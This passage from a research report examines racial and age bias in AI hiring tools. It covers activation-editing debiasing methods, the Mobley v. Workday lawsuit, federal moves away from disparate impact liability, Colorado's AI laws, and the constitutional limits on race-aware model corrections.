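Further training has had mixed results. Kondapally and colleagues trained a small Llama model to give both versions of a tweet the rating it had originally given the standard one. When the model rated the versions separately, the gap between their ratings shrank for about half of the traits and grew for others, including intelligence. When it rated them side by side, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight. Telling the model to be fair sometimes worked better, but the effect varied more between runs.

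Karvonen and Marks got the best results in realistic tasks by editing a model's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes text. They first averaged the activations for prompts about Black people and for otherwise similar prompts about white people. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, *u*, along which the model represents race. At every layer, they then replaced each set of activations *v* with

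*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*,

where *v*·*u* is the position of *v* along that direction and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups. If white candidates average 3 on this scale and Black candidates average 1, the edit sets everyone to 2 and leaves the rest of the information alone. They did the same for sex.

In the four edited models, the remaining gaps were usually below 1 percentage point and never above 2.5. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership in an alumni group from a historically Black college, which would remain on a résumé after the name was removed. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The résumé tests were more realistic than most, but they covered only information technology and generally left out detailed job descriptions.

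Sun and colleagues reduced bias with almost the opposite edit. When they inserted activations from a phrase that was clearly about race, biased word pairings fell from 97.3 to 71.2 percent, which is still far from neutral. The two results are compatible if the problems differ. In the word task, the model seems to have failed to detect that race was involved, while in hiring it detected race and this affected its decision. A developer would have to know which problem a model has before choosing an edit.

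Editing a model's activations can also help with dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six models preferred to continue text in that dialect with standard English, and that editing activations changed this preference more than instructions or further training did. The study measured only wording preferences, so it does not show whether editing would make decisions about jobs or housing fairer.

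All of these edits require access to a model's internal computations, which a company that rents a closed model over the internet normally doesn't have. The company has to rely on the developer, or write instructions and test them with its own job ads and applications.

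## Hiring software and the law on unintended discrimination

An employer that rents screening software usually cannot inspect how it works, and the applicants it rejects know even less. In *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in February 2023 in federal court in San Francisco, rejected applicants are suing Workday, which makes such software. The judge has ruled on whether applicants may sue a vendor, but no court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. The case rests on disparate impact, a legal theory that the federal government began to abandon two years after the suit was filed.

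### What Mobley alleges

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 with a disability. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening features, and that all of them rejected him. Some rejections allegedly came within hours, which the plaintiffs take as a sign that nobody had read the application, according to the radio station Dayton's BIN 1340 in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (2026). His résumé names Morehouse College, a historically Black college, so software could in principle pick up his race without having it as an input.

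Workday says that one of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, extracts skills from the job posting and the applicant's résumé, compares them, and reports the match to the employer as "strong," "good," "fair" or "low." The two sides disagree about what a second tool, the Workday Assessment Connector, does, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). Mobley alleges that it detects when an employer disfavors people in a protected group and then recommends fewer of them. Workday's lawyers told the judge that it only connects customers to other companies' AI, but they offered no evidence for this. The plaintiffs now also challenge Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits a job, and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters.

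To explain the bias, Mobley alleges that some of the software learns from an employer's current staff, using resemblance to them as the label for who would do the job well. If most of the staff are young and white, a model trained this way could give older and Black applicants lower scores without anyone intending it. Workday disputes that it trains its AI this way.

### Why he could sue the vendor

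The jobs Mobley was rejected for were with Workday's customers, not with Workday itself. The employment statutes cover employers, employment agencies and unions. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), Judge Rita Lin did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But the statutes also treat an employer's agent as an employer. In July 2024, Lin held that Workday could be an agent, because Mobley had plausibly alleged that its customers delegated the traditional work of rejecting some applicants and advancing others to its tools.

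She explained the limit of this idea using the example of a spreadsheet. If an employer uses one to sort applicants by age and ignores everyone above a cutoff, the company that sold the spreadsheet is not liable. Workday would not be liable either if its software only applied criteria that the employer had chosen, but it can be liable where its own AI takes part in the decision.

This works well for a cutoff that a manager typed in. It is harder to apply to a model trained on data about an employer's own staff, as Mobley alleges, because the employer supplied the preference and the vendor's software turned it into a score. Lin has not decided how much of any disparity comes from the preference and how much from the software.

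She rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate, which left the claim of disparate impact, as is common in cases about software. An applicant who gets a rejection email has no way to learn what the designers intended, and the designers may never have thought about race or age. But with records of enough applicants, a statistician can check whether a tool passes members of one group less often. Since *Griggs*, plaintiffs who show such a gap have not had to prove a motive to make the employer justify the practice.

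### The rulings so far

On May 16, 2025, Lin let the age claim go forward as a nationwide collective, a group suit that people must choose to join. People aged 40 and over can join if, since September 2020, they applied for jobs and Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their applications without recommending them. The standard at this stage is low, and the main effect of approval is that applicants receive notice of the suit. Lin reasoned that the central question, whether the AI has a disparate impact on people over 40, has one answer for the whole group, even if some employers pay more attention to the scores than others. Members did not have to show that they were qualified for each job, because the alleged injury was having to compete on unequal terms.

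More rulings followed in 2026.

| When | Ruling |
|---|---|
| March | Job applicants, not just employees, may bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law |
| About June 1 | Attorney-client privilege lets Workday withhold its bias-testing data |
| June 22 | The claims under California law stay in the case, as does a claim that the software uses proxies for disability, such as gaps in employment |
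| June 22 | The claim about Asian American applicants is out, because the plaintiffs did not follow the procedure for adding it |
| Early July | Workday may not appeal the age ruling while the case is going on |

HR Dive reported the March ruling, and the other rulings come from Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* and Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday lost most of these arguments, but its win on the bias-testing data may matter a great deal because the tests would be the most direct evidence of whether scores differ by group. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) explains that Lin also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, which belongs to the employers. Without such data, plaintiffs get little use from a theory that lets them rely on statistics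 instead of motives.

### Workday's defense

Workday says the claims are false. It told Fortune (2025) that its AI compares an applicant's qualifications with those the employer asked for, that nobody trained it to use or even identify race, age or disability, and that customers keep full control over whom they hire. This is a good defense against a charge of intent but a weaker one against a charge of disparate impact, since the hospital software that predicted costs did not use race either.

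Workday's filings of November 10, 2026 are more damaging to the plaintiffs. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that more than 15,000 people have joined the age collective and that Workday asked Lin to break it up. Workday argues that, for the overwhelming majority of them, there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data Workday and others produced did not include it. The expert also would not give an opinion on causation.

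Workday also says the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and at nearly 500 that had not. If that is right, something other than the software may explain the rejections, such as recruiters' own prejudice or a crowded job market. But the plaintiffs joined the suit because almost every employer had turned them down, so their experiences would probably look alike at both groups of employers whether or not the software contributed. A better test would compare how often older and younger applicants advance when a feature is on and when it is off, but no one has given the court such a comparison.

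Lin will hear Workday's request on March 9, 2027, together with the plaintiffs' request to bring their race, sex, age and disability claims as class actions.

### One rule at many employers

The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say people submitted more than 356 million applications through the company's recruiting software in 2024. Workday counts more than 11,500 organizations as customers. Only some of them use the AI features, but a scoring rule in such a product could reach more people than North Carolina's literacy test did. Does it matter legally that a private rule can reach as many people as a public one?

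Suppose ten employers each use a screening tool that wrongly rejects 20 percent of qualified applicants. If the tools err independently, the chance that all ten reject a given qualified applicant is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If the employers all use the same tool and it judges the applicant the same way each time, the chance is 20 percent. People usually get around one unreasonable employer by applying elsewhere, but that doesn't help if the other employers' tool makes the same error. Real products fall somewhere in between. Candidate Skills Match, for instance, compares the résumé with a different posting each time.

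This is a reason to treat scale as legally relevant, and the law already does so to some extent. The Civil Rights Act covers employers, but also unions and employment agencies, which can keep a worker out of many jobs. Scale also makes a remedy more efficient, because one change to a widely used model could correct thousands of employers' decisions.

On the other side, sharing a tool does not change the number of mistakes in the example. Each employer still wrongly rejects 20 percent of the qualified applicants, but the rejections are concentrated on the same people. A shared tool may also be fairer than the recruiters it replaces, in which case its wide use does good. Workday's customers can also switch a feature off or buy another product, whereas a Virginia school board before *Brown* could not opt out of segregation. Applicants have no such choice, but they have no choice about a single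 employer's methods either.

Workday argued that the suit was too big. It told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period, and that notifying applicants of the suit could invite hundreds of millions of claims. Lin rejected this argument, writing, "Allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice." That seems right, since otherwise a company could avoid a group suit by affecting enough people.

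De jure segregation requires government, which can use force and leaves people no lawful alternative, so the scoring rule's wide reach does not make it like a segregation law. Wide reach is a good reason for legislatures to cover vendors by statute and for judges to hear similar claims together. But it does not justify calling a popular product's defaults de jure, which Lin did not need to do.

### The federal withdrawal

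On April 23, 2025, three weeks before the collective won approval, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, it directed the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the employment laws, to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. The order's stated objection is that the theory creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of unlawful discrimination wherever groups' outcomes differ. The EEOC had earlier supported Mobley in court.

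A president cannot repeal a statute by executive order, but agencies can change their own rules. The easiest law to narrow this way was Title VI, which covers organizations that receive federal money, because its text does not mention effects and the ban on unjustified disparities came from agencies' regulations. On December 10, 2025, the Justice Department published a rule removing that ban from its own regulations. The department argued that Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination and gives no agency the power to prohibit anything more. The transport and health departments changed their Title VI rules in 2026.

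These changes had an immediate effect because only the agencies could enforce those rules. The Justice Department funds many city police forces, so it could once have objected to patrol software that kept sending officers to Black neighborhoods based on old arrest records. Now, under Title VI, it would have to show that the city intended to treat people differently by race.

Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment, was harder for the administration to change because Congress wrote disparate impact into it in 1991. An employer whose practice "causes a disparate impact" must show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity." No agency can remove this language from the statute, so the administration turned to interpreting it.

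### The opinion of June 9, 2026

The EEOC's chair asked the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on what the law means, whether these provisions are constitutional as the EEOC applies them. The office concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that they are not.

The argument against disparate impact liability begins with *Washington v. Davis*, under which the Constitution guarantees equal treatment, not equal results. Almost every hiring method produces a gap between some groups, so an employer who can be held liable for a gap has a reason to watch its racial numbers and adjust them, which is itself discrimination. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a fire department promotion exam because white firefighters had done better on it. The Supreme Court held that this violated Title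 VII because the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate impact case. Justice Scalia added in a concurrence that if the government may not discriminate by race, it may not pressure employers to do so either.

The office did not conclude that the statute must fall. It read the statute narrowly enough to avoid the problem, treating disparate impact as a way to "smoke out" hidden intent. On this reading, a gap leads to liability only when the circumstances suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. Three limits follow:

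- An employer needs only a reasonable business purpose for a practice. Aptitude tests, background checks, SAT scores and high school diplomas count as job-related unless someone shows otherwise.
- The applicant must prove that the particular practice caused the gap, and that outside factors or the employer's other practices did not.
- The applicant must propose an alternative that narrows the gap and works just as well, including on cost. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer wins.

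The opinion also rejects the 1978 federal guidelines on employee selection. Under them, an employer whose selection process produces a gap is expected to run a validation study, which checks whether people who score well also do well at work. The office counted 34 "essential" requirements just for documenting one type of study and called them an unlawful burden. The paperwork may well be excessive, but a validation study is also how an employer would find out whether a vendor's AI score predicts job performance.

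The office is right that disparate impact can push employers toward counting by race, as *Ricci* shows. The office's reading of the statute is harder to accept. It presumes that diplomas and aptitude tests are job-related, but those are the two requirements that Duke Power could not justify in *Griggs*. The lower courts in that case had found no discriminatory purpose. The office replies that the facts showed at least a serious risk of one, because the company had segregated its jobs and introduced the tests on the day the law took effect. The office may be right about that, but the Supreme Court did not rest its decision on hidden intent. It wrote that Congress had aimed the Act at the consequences of employment practices, "not simply the motivation."

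The office relies heavily on *Inclusive Communities* for the idea that "necessity" means little more than "reasonable," but that case interpreted a housing statute that does not contain the words "business necessity." The office cites *Wards Cove*, among other cases, for its strict view of alternatives. In 1991, Congress told courts to apply the law on alternatives as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before *Wards Cove* was decided.

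The Supreme Court's decision in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) gives the office better support. The case concerned a part of the Voting Rights Act that Congress had amended to prohibit discriminatory results. The Court held that even this provision imposes liability only when the circumstances give rise to a strong inference of intentional discrimination. It might read Title VII the same way.

### Whom the opinion binds

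The law firm Epstein Becker Green says the opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a change in the statute. Judges may ignore it. Rejected applicants can still sue under Title VII and state law, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). In *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects court challenges that use the office's arguments.

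Losing the EEOC's help still hurts applicants. The agency can investigate an employer and demand its records, which the plaintiffs in *Mobley* have struggled to obtain. Private lawyers also have to pay for experts and years of litigation before they know whether there is a disparity to prove.

The opinion expressly leaves age discrimination aside, because courts applying the Constitution review classifications by age less strictly than those by race. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate impact claims under the age law since 2005, though employers can defend against them more easily. So the opinion doesn't apply to the age collective, the most advanced part of Mobley's case. His race claim, which resembles *Griggs* much more closely, is more vulnerable to the opinion.

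The California claims give the plaintiffs another legal basis for their case. Workday argued that California's civil rights law should not apply, but Lin found that the company's headquarters in the state was enough for the claims to continue. Other states can write rules specifically for AI, as Colorado did before its law was challenged in court. In lending, borrowers also depend more on state law because the federal government has removed the effects test from Regulation B.

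### When the cause of a gap decides the case

Suppose an employer's screening tool advances 30 percent of white applicants and 18 percent of Black applicants. The table compares how a Title VII claim would probably go under the traditional approach and under the opinion's approach, depending on what caused the gap.

| Cause of the gap | Traditional approach | Opinion's approach |
|---|---|---|
| A manager asked for a tool that would let fewer Black applicants through | Applicants win | Applicants win |
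| The tool favors people who once played lacrosse, which has nothing to do with the job | Applicants win | Applicants may win |
| The tool penalizes gaps in employment, and nobody has checked whether they predict performance | Employer must prove that they matter, and may fail | Employer probably wins |
| The tool requires a skill that the job clearly needs, and fewer Black applicants had the chance to learn it | Employer wins unless applicants find a better alternative | Employer wins |

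The third row is probably the most important for trained models. A model gives weight to an input because that input predicted the label in past records, so the vendor can nearly always point to some correlation. Under the traditional approach, the employer would also have to show that the label measures ability to do the job. If a plausible business reason is enough, the employer might only have to show a correlation with its past hiring or promotion decisions, even if prejudice affected them.

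The opinion would also require applicants to deal with why the gap exists, which they did not have to do under *Griggs*. Under the opinion's rule on causation, an employer could argue that unequal schooling produced the gap and its software merely recorded it. Stronger evidence that past official segregation explains the applicants' scores would make it easier for the employer to argue that its own tool did not cause the gap.

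## Colorado's AI law and the use of race to correct bias

While federal agencies were abandoning disparate impact, states could still write their own rules. In 2024, Colorado passed the country's first broad law on AI in important decisions about people, which required companies to look for discrimination in their models before anyone sued. Colorado never put the law into practice. An AI company and the Justice Department challenged it in April 2026, arguing that the law itself compelled discrimination, and the legislature replaced it a month later. Their challenge raises the question of whether anyone may use race to correct a racial disparity, which affects nearly every remedy for biased software.

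### What the 2024 law required

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined algorithmic discrimination as any condition in which the use of an AI system results in "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavors people because of a protected trait, such as race, sex, age, disability or limited English proficiency. The definition therefore covered both disparate treatment and disparate impact.

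The main duties applied to "high-risk" systems, those that made, or were a substantial factor in making, decisions about schooling, jobs, loans, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. Both the developer and the company using the system had to take "reasonable care" to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination.

An employer that rented screening software would have needed a risk management program, an impact assessment every year and after any substantial change, and a yearly check that the software was not discriminating. The vendor would have had to tell its customers what kind of data the system was trained on and how it had been tested for discrimination. If the vendor discovered that a system in use had probably discriminated, it would have had 90 days to tell the state's attorney general. A company that did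 all this would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care, though the attorney general could have tried to rebut that presumption.

The definition made exceptions for a company testing its own system for discrimination and for a company using a system solely to widen its pool of applicants, customers or participants in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination." A nursing school could presumably have used a model to find neighborhoods that its advertisements had never reached. It is less clear whether the term "participant pool" would have let the school favor some applicants over others.

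### The lawsuit and the new law

The law was due to take effect in February 2026, but the legislature postponed it to June 30. On April 9, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, asked a federal court in Colorado to block it. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, list xAI's four claims: the law restricted and compelled speech, regulated business outside Colorado, was too vague, and denied equal protection.

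On April 24, the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on the equal protection claim alone. It argued that the law compelled discrimination by making companies prevent unintended disparate impact, and authorized discrimination through its exception for diversity. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI would file that request after Weiser finished writing rules.

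Governor Jared Polis, who had signed the 2024 law with reservations, signed its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on May 14. The table compares the two laws.

| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Reasonable care | None |
| Risk program and impact assessments | Yes | No |
| Exception for widening diversity | Yes | No |
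| Notice that a system is in use | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation after an adverse decision | Yes | Yes, within 30 days |
| Chance to correct wrong personal data | Yes | Yes |
| Chance to contest the decision | Appeal | Human review, where commercially reasonable |

The new law leaves discrimination to Colorado's existing civil rights laws, but it makes clear that both the developer of a system and the company using it can be liable under them. Courts must divide the fault between the two, and a contract that shifts one company's share to the other is void. The developer is responsible only if its customer used the system as intended. For claims under Colorado law, this answers much of the question of vendor liability that the plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday* had to litigate.

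The new law will do less to reveal a disparity. A rejected applicant can find out what part the software played and what kinds of data about her it used, but not how often it rejected people of other races. The human reviewer must not simply "default to the system output," so the review may catch an absurd rejection. But a reviewer who sees one file at a time will not notice that a system passes 36 percent of one group and 21 percent of another. The old law's yearly reviews would at least have made someone check for such a disparity. The new law also excludes advertising, so it would not cover a system like Facebook's ad delivery.

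EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from a privacy group that criticized the cuts, noted that some or all of xAI's claims might now be moot. The new version removes both provisions the Justice Department had targeted, the duty of care and the diversity exception. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that the lawsuit was still going in early October, with enforcement suspended. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that a July Trump administration proposal against state AI laws specifically mentioned the repealed Colorado law.

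The new law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, though xAI's challenge could delay it (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). Weiser must adopt rules by the same day. His office published a draft on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26, where business groups complained about the tight schedule and conflicts with existing laws (Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*). The office said it would focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations." Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this statement was not binding, and asked for at least twelve months after the final rules. EPIC and two other advocacy groups wanted stronger rules. As of November 20, the start date had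 not changed (Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, 2026).

### The argument that the remedy discriminates

The Justice Department's main argument can outlive the law it attacked, because it would apply to any state that holds companies responsible for unintended disparities. Spelled out, it runs as follows:

1. The state makes companies answer for unequal effects that they did not intend.
2. To stay out of trouble, companies adjust their models until the groups' results are closer together, and to do that they have to take race into account.
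3. Such an adjustment treats individuals differently because of their race.
4. Since the state compels the adjustment, the unequal treatment is the state's own.
5. A state needs an exceptionally strong reason to treat people differently by race, and a disparity that nobody caused on purpose is not one.

If all of this is right, Colorado was responding to a de facto disparity with a de jure classification. The government would have deliberately imposed a racial distinction, though not de jure segregation, because nobody would be separating anyone.

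The claim about liability is partly right, because Colorado's law covered impact without intent. But it covered only "unlawful" impact, and a company could meet its duty by taking reasonable care even if some disparity remained. An employer that tested its software, found a gap, and had a good business reason for the practice might well have avoided liability. However, the definition did not explain which impacts were unlawful, so a cautious company could have treated every gap as a risk, which supports the Justice Department's case.

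The evidence is mixed on whether companies would then adjust for race. Many of the lenders interviewed refused to give up any accuracy to reduce a disparity and kept racial data away from the people building the models, although they had worked under a disparate impact rule for decades. Meta, however, built its Variance Reduction System, which had numerical targets for race, because of a government lawsuit.

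*Ricci v. DeStefano* is the clearest judicial example of this pressure. In 2003, 118 New Haven firefighters took exams for promotion to lieutenant and captain, and the city discarded the results after no Black candidate scored high enough for any of the 15 open positions. Frank Ricci, who is dyslexic, had paid a neighbor to read the textbooks onto tape and had studied for 8 to 13 hours a day. The city lost, but Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion allowed an employer to consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. New Haven had instead changed the outcome after candidates had relied on the rules.

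### Four ways to use race in a model

Developers can use race at several points, and the claim that adjustment means unequal treatment fits some of them much better than others.

A developer can measure disparities by recording or estimating people's race and comparing results across groups, which changes nobody's score. In *Parents Involved*, Justice Kennedy wrote that school boards could still track statistics by race. It is hard to see how measurement alone could be unequal treatment, although the Office of Legal Counsel is concerned about what employers do with the results.

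**Repairing data.** If a model has seen few Black borrowers, its developer can collect more records. If managers' ratings were biased, the developer can replace them with a better label. A more aggressive method, which the computer scientists Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders described in 2012, gives each training record the weight

*w* = (group's share of records × label's share of records) / share of records with both.

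Suppose half of the records belong to Black employees and half to white employees. Half of all records carry the label "successful," but only 15 percent of all records are of Black employees with that label. Each record of a successful Black employee then counts for 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.15, or about 1.67, while each record of a successful white employee counts for about 0.71. In the weighted data, success is equally common in both groups. This brings the data closer to the truth if prejudice produced the original gap, but distorts them if the labels were accurate. The model applies the same formula to every new applicant, but the developer used employees' race to decide how much their records should count.

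**Choosing between models.** The developer builds several models, none of which uses race, and compares their results by group before picking one.

**Setting different thresholds.** The developer keeps one model but requires different scores from different groups.

In an example with invented figures, an employer has 600 white applicants, 400 Black applicants and 300 interviews to give. For both groups, a score of 70 means a 70 percent chance of doing the job well. Model A uses gaps in employment, and Model B leaves them out.

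| Method | White applicants interviewed | Black applicants interviewed | Expected good workers among the 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, cutoff of 70 for everyone | 216 (36%) | 84 (21%) | 240 |
| Model B, cutoff of 70 for everyone | 198 (33%) | 102 (25.5%) | 239 |
| Model A, cutoff of 74 for white and 64 for Black applicants | 180 (30%) | 120 (30%) | 238 |

Separate cutoffs close the 15-point gap completely but lose about two good workers. Choosing Model B narrows the gap to 7.5 points and loses about one. Accuracy therefore does not explain why the law should treat them differently. The reason is that separate cutoffs make an applicant's result depend on her own race, while Model B does not. With separate cutoffs, a white applicant who scores 72 under Model A is rejected, but she would get an interview if she were Black and everything else stayed the same. That is disparate treatment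 under the same test that applies when a language model changes its answer with an applicant's name.

Since 1991, Title VII has expressly forbidden employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or to use different cutoffs, because of race. A court would probably apply this ban to scores from AI screening tools. If Colorado had required separate cutoffs by race, the Justice Department would have had a very strong case, but the 2024 law did not mention them.

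### Whether choosing a fairer model is discrimination

Choosing Model B is the difficult case. Eighteen fewer white applicants get interviews, and the employer compared the models because of race.

The law professor Pauline Kim defends such choices in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022). She argues that courts should first ask whether a particular step discriminates against anyone, whereas other scholars had assumed that any use of race to reduce bias was a kind of affirmative action and looked for ways to justify it. Building a model involves dozens of choices about data, labels and inputs, and no possible result is the natural default from which the others depart. A white applicant who would have passed under Model A has lost something only if she was entitled to Model A, and she has no such entitlement when the employer has not yet announced its criteria. Many race-aware steps therefore need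 no special justification, though separate cutoffs by race probably still would.

Kim's argument is persuasive when Model A is flawed. If gaps in employment do little to predict how well people work, an employer that stops using them is correcting a mistake, and it may have needed racial data to notice. The argument also fits *Ricci*, since the employer is still designing its test. It is weaker if the models are equally good and the racial result is the only reason for choosing one. Under the Supreme Court's decision on hiring preferences for veterans, officials act with a discriminatory purpose if they choose a policy *because of* its effect on a group. With only 300 interviews to give, choosing the model that selects more Black applicants is the same as choosing the one that selects fewer white applicants. The case about middle schools in Montgomery County may show how the current Court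 regards neutral criteria that officials adopt for their racial results, at least in the public sector.

Thomas Nachbar, also a law professor, takes a less permissive position in *Algorithmic Fairness, Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021). He objects to treating fairness as a quantity for engineers to maximize, because discrimination law mostly limits what a decision-maker may do. He also separates the decision to reject an old process from the decision to adopt a new one, and argues that the two must meet different legal requirements. The employer might therefore be allowed to abandon Model A because of its results, but not to generate a thousand replacements and choose the one with the smallest racial gap.

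That division has some practical appeal because it would let a company stop using a bad model without a long legal inquiry. But it is hard to maintain when a company rejects and adopts models in the same step. A lender that chooses one of 1,000 candidate models rejects the other 999. The lender also cannot use the division to decide which model to adopt if all the candidates are equally accurate.

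### When a state compels the choice

The equal protection guarantee does not bind a private company, so the Justice Department also had to attribute the company's adjustments to Colorado. The best precedent for doing so is *Peterson v. City of Greenville* (1963). In 1960, ten young Black people sat down at a department store's lunch counter in Greenville, South Carolina, where a city ordinance required restaurants to segregate. The manager closed the counter, and the police arrested them for trespassing. The Supreme Court reversed their convictions. Although the store was private, the city had commanded the result, so it did not matter whether the manager would have excluded them anyway.

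Under *Peterson*, a state that ordered employers to use separate cutoffs could not blame the employers for using them. But Greenville's ordinance left restaurants no lawful way to serve customers of all races together, while Colorado's law left companies many ways to take care, including using better data and labels. A company that chose separate cutoffs would have picked the legally riskiest method, which other laws would often have forbidden.

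The complaint about the diversity exception also has a precedent. In 1964, California's voters amended the state constitution to let property owners refuse to sell or rent to anyone they chose. The Supreme Court struck the amendment down in *Reitman v. Mulkey* (1967) because it would encourage private discrimination. The Justice Department could argue that Colorado encouraged discrimination in the same way by exempting one favored kind. Colorado had a fair answer, since its exception removed liability only under this one law and left every other civil rights law in force. Widening a pool also does not require turning anyone away. Still, the exception was the more vulnerable part of the law because it was carelessly broad. The state could have limited it to outreach.

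### What can justify a racial classification

If a state classifies people by race, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires the state to have a compelling reason and to fit the classification closely to it. In *City of Richmond v. J.A. Croson Co.* (1989), the Supreme Court decided what kind of past discrimination counts as a compelling reason. Richmond, Virginia, required its main construction contractors to subcontract at least 30 percent of a contract's value to minority-owned firms. Half of the city's residents were Black, but minority-owned firms had received only 0.67 percent of its main construction contracts over five years. A plumbing contractor sued after it lost a job at the city jail.

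The Supreme Court struck the plan down, 6–3. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that discrimination in society generally could not support a racial quota, because such a claim has no natural limit and courts cannot measure it. The city needed evidence of identified discrimination in its own construction industry. Comparing contracts with population did not provide that evidence, because the relevant comparison was with firms qualified to do the work. The plan also covered Aleuts, an Alaskan people, though there was no sign that Richmond had ever discriminated against an Aleut. But O'Connor wrote that a city could act if it had become a "passive participant" in exclusion by local companies, a point that matters for vendors and their customers.

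*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) ruled out most other reasons for considering race. The Supreme Court held that Harvard and the University of North Carolina could not consider applicants' race to achieve a diverse student body. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the universities' goals were too vague for a court to measure and that their programs had no logical end point. He added that, because places are limited, a benefit for some applicants disadvantages others. Outside higher education, he named only two interests that the Court's precedents had accepted as compelling: avoiding serious dangers such as a prison race riot, and remedying "specific, identified instances of past discrimination that violated the Constitution or a statute."

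In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the Supreme Court considered whether complying with a civil rights statute could justify a state's use of race. Louisiana had drawn one majority-Black congressional district out of six. After Black voters sued under Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, the legislature drew a second. Other voters then sued, calling the new map a racial gerrymander. On April 29, 2026, five days after the Justice Department moved to join xAI's case, the Court agreed with those voters. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026), Justice Samuel Alito's majority opinion required evidence supporting a strong inference of intentional discrimination. The evidence did not meet that standard, so Section 2 did not require the second district and Louisiana had no compelling reason to use race.

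Justice Elena Kagan wrote in dissent that proving a racial motive is "nearly impossible" when a state can say it acted for partisan advantage. Just Security published a similar criticism that the ruling ignores the word "results," which Congress added to the statute in 1982.

*Callais* helps the Justice Department because it shows that a government cannot justify sorting people by race just by pointing to a law about unequal results. But the decision does not mean that Colorado cannot pass such a law. The Court read Section 2 narrowly partly because Congress was enforcing the Fifteenth Amendment, which forbids only intentional discrimination, and Congress may not stray too far from the right it enforces. A state does not need to be enforcing a constitutional right to regulate business. It can use its general powers, as long as it does not violate the Constitution.

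The Court also suggested that people who challenge an electoral map can have a computer draw many alternatives that meet the state's legitimate goals without using race as a criterion. If such maps contain more majority-minority districts and the state rejected them for no good reason, a court may infer a racial motive. This resembles the search for a less discriminatory algorithm. An employer that sees an equally good model with a smaller racial gap and rejects it without explanation has arguably given its opponents evidence of intent.

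### Correcting only what one has caused

Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang tried to work within these limits in *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020). They expected courts to treat many technical fixes as affirmative action and thought the university cases left almost no room for formulas that give race a fixed weight. They saw more promise in contracting cases such as *Croson*, which allow explicit, numerical remedies if an institution has evidence of its own discrimination. The size of the correction should then match the institution's responsibility for the present disparity.

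Suppose the employer in the example finds that its own managers' biased ratings account for 5 points of the 15-percentage-point gap between white and Black applicants. Ho and Xiang's principle would support a correction of 5 points, but not 15. The employer would still have to find a method that Title VII allows, such as replacing the ratings.

*Students for Fair Admissions* came three years later, but it left this route open by preserving remedies for identified discrimination. The route is narrow. It suits a university still using a test score it once adopted to exclude Black students, and the restoration of kidney waiting time came close to fitting because there was evidence for each patient. It offers little to a new lender whose applicants' families were turned away by the FHA, or to a developer whose model learned from the writing of millions of strangers. Both would be correcting for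 discrimination by others, which Richmond was not allowed to do. An institution would also need a causal estimate, which is seldom available, and would have to publish evidence of its own discrimination before it was allowed to help.

The de jure and de facto distinction therefore still fully applies to race-based corrections. Even an institution acting voluntarily may have to trace a disparity to identified discrimination before it can treat individuals differently by race to reduce it. Who caused the disparity should not matter for measurement or honest repairs to data.

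### Europe's rule on sensitive data

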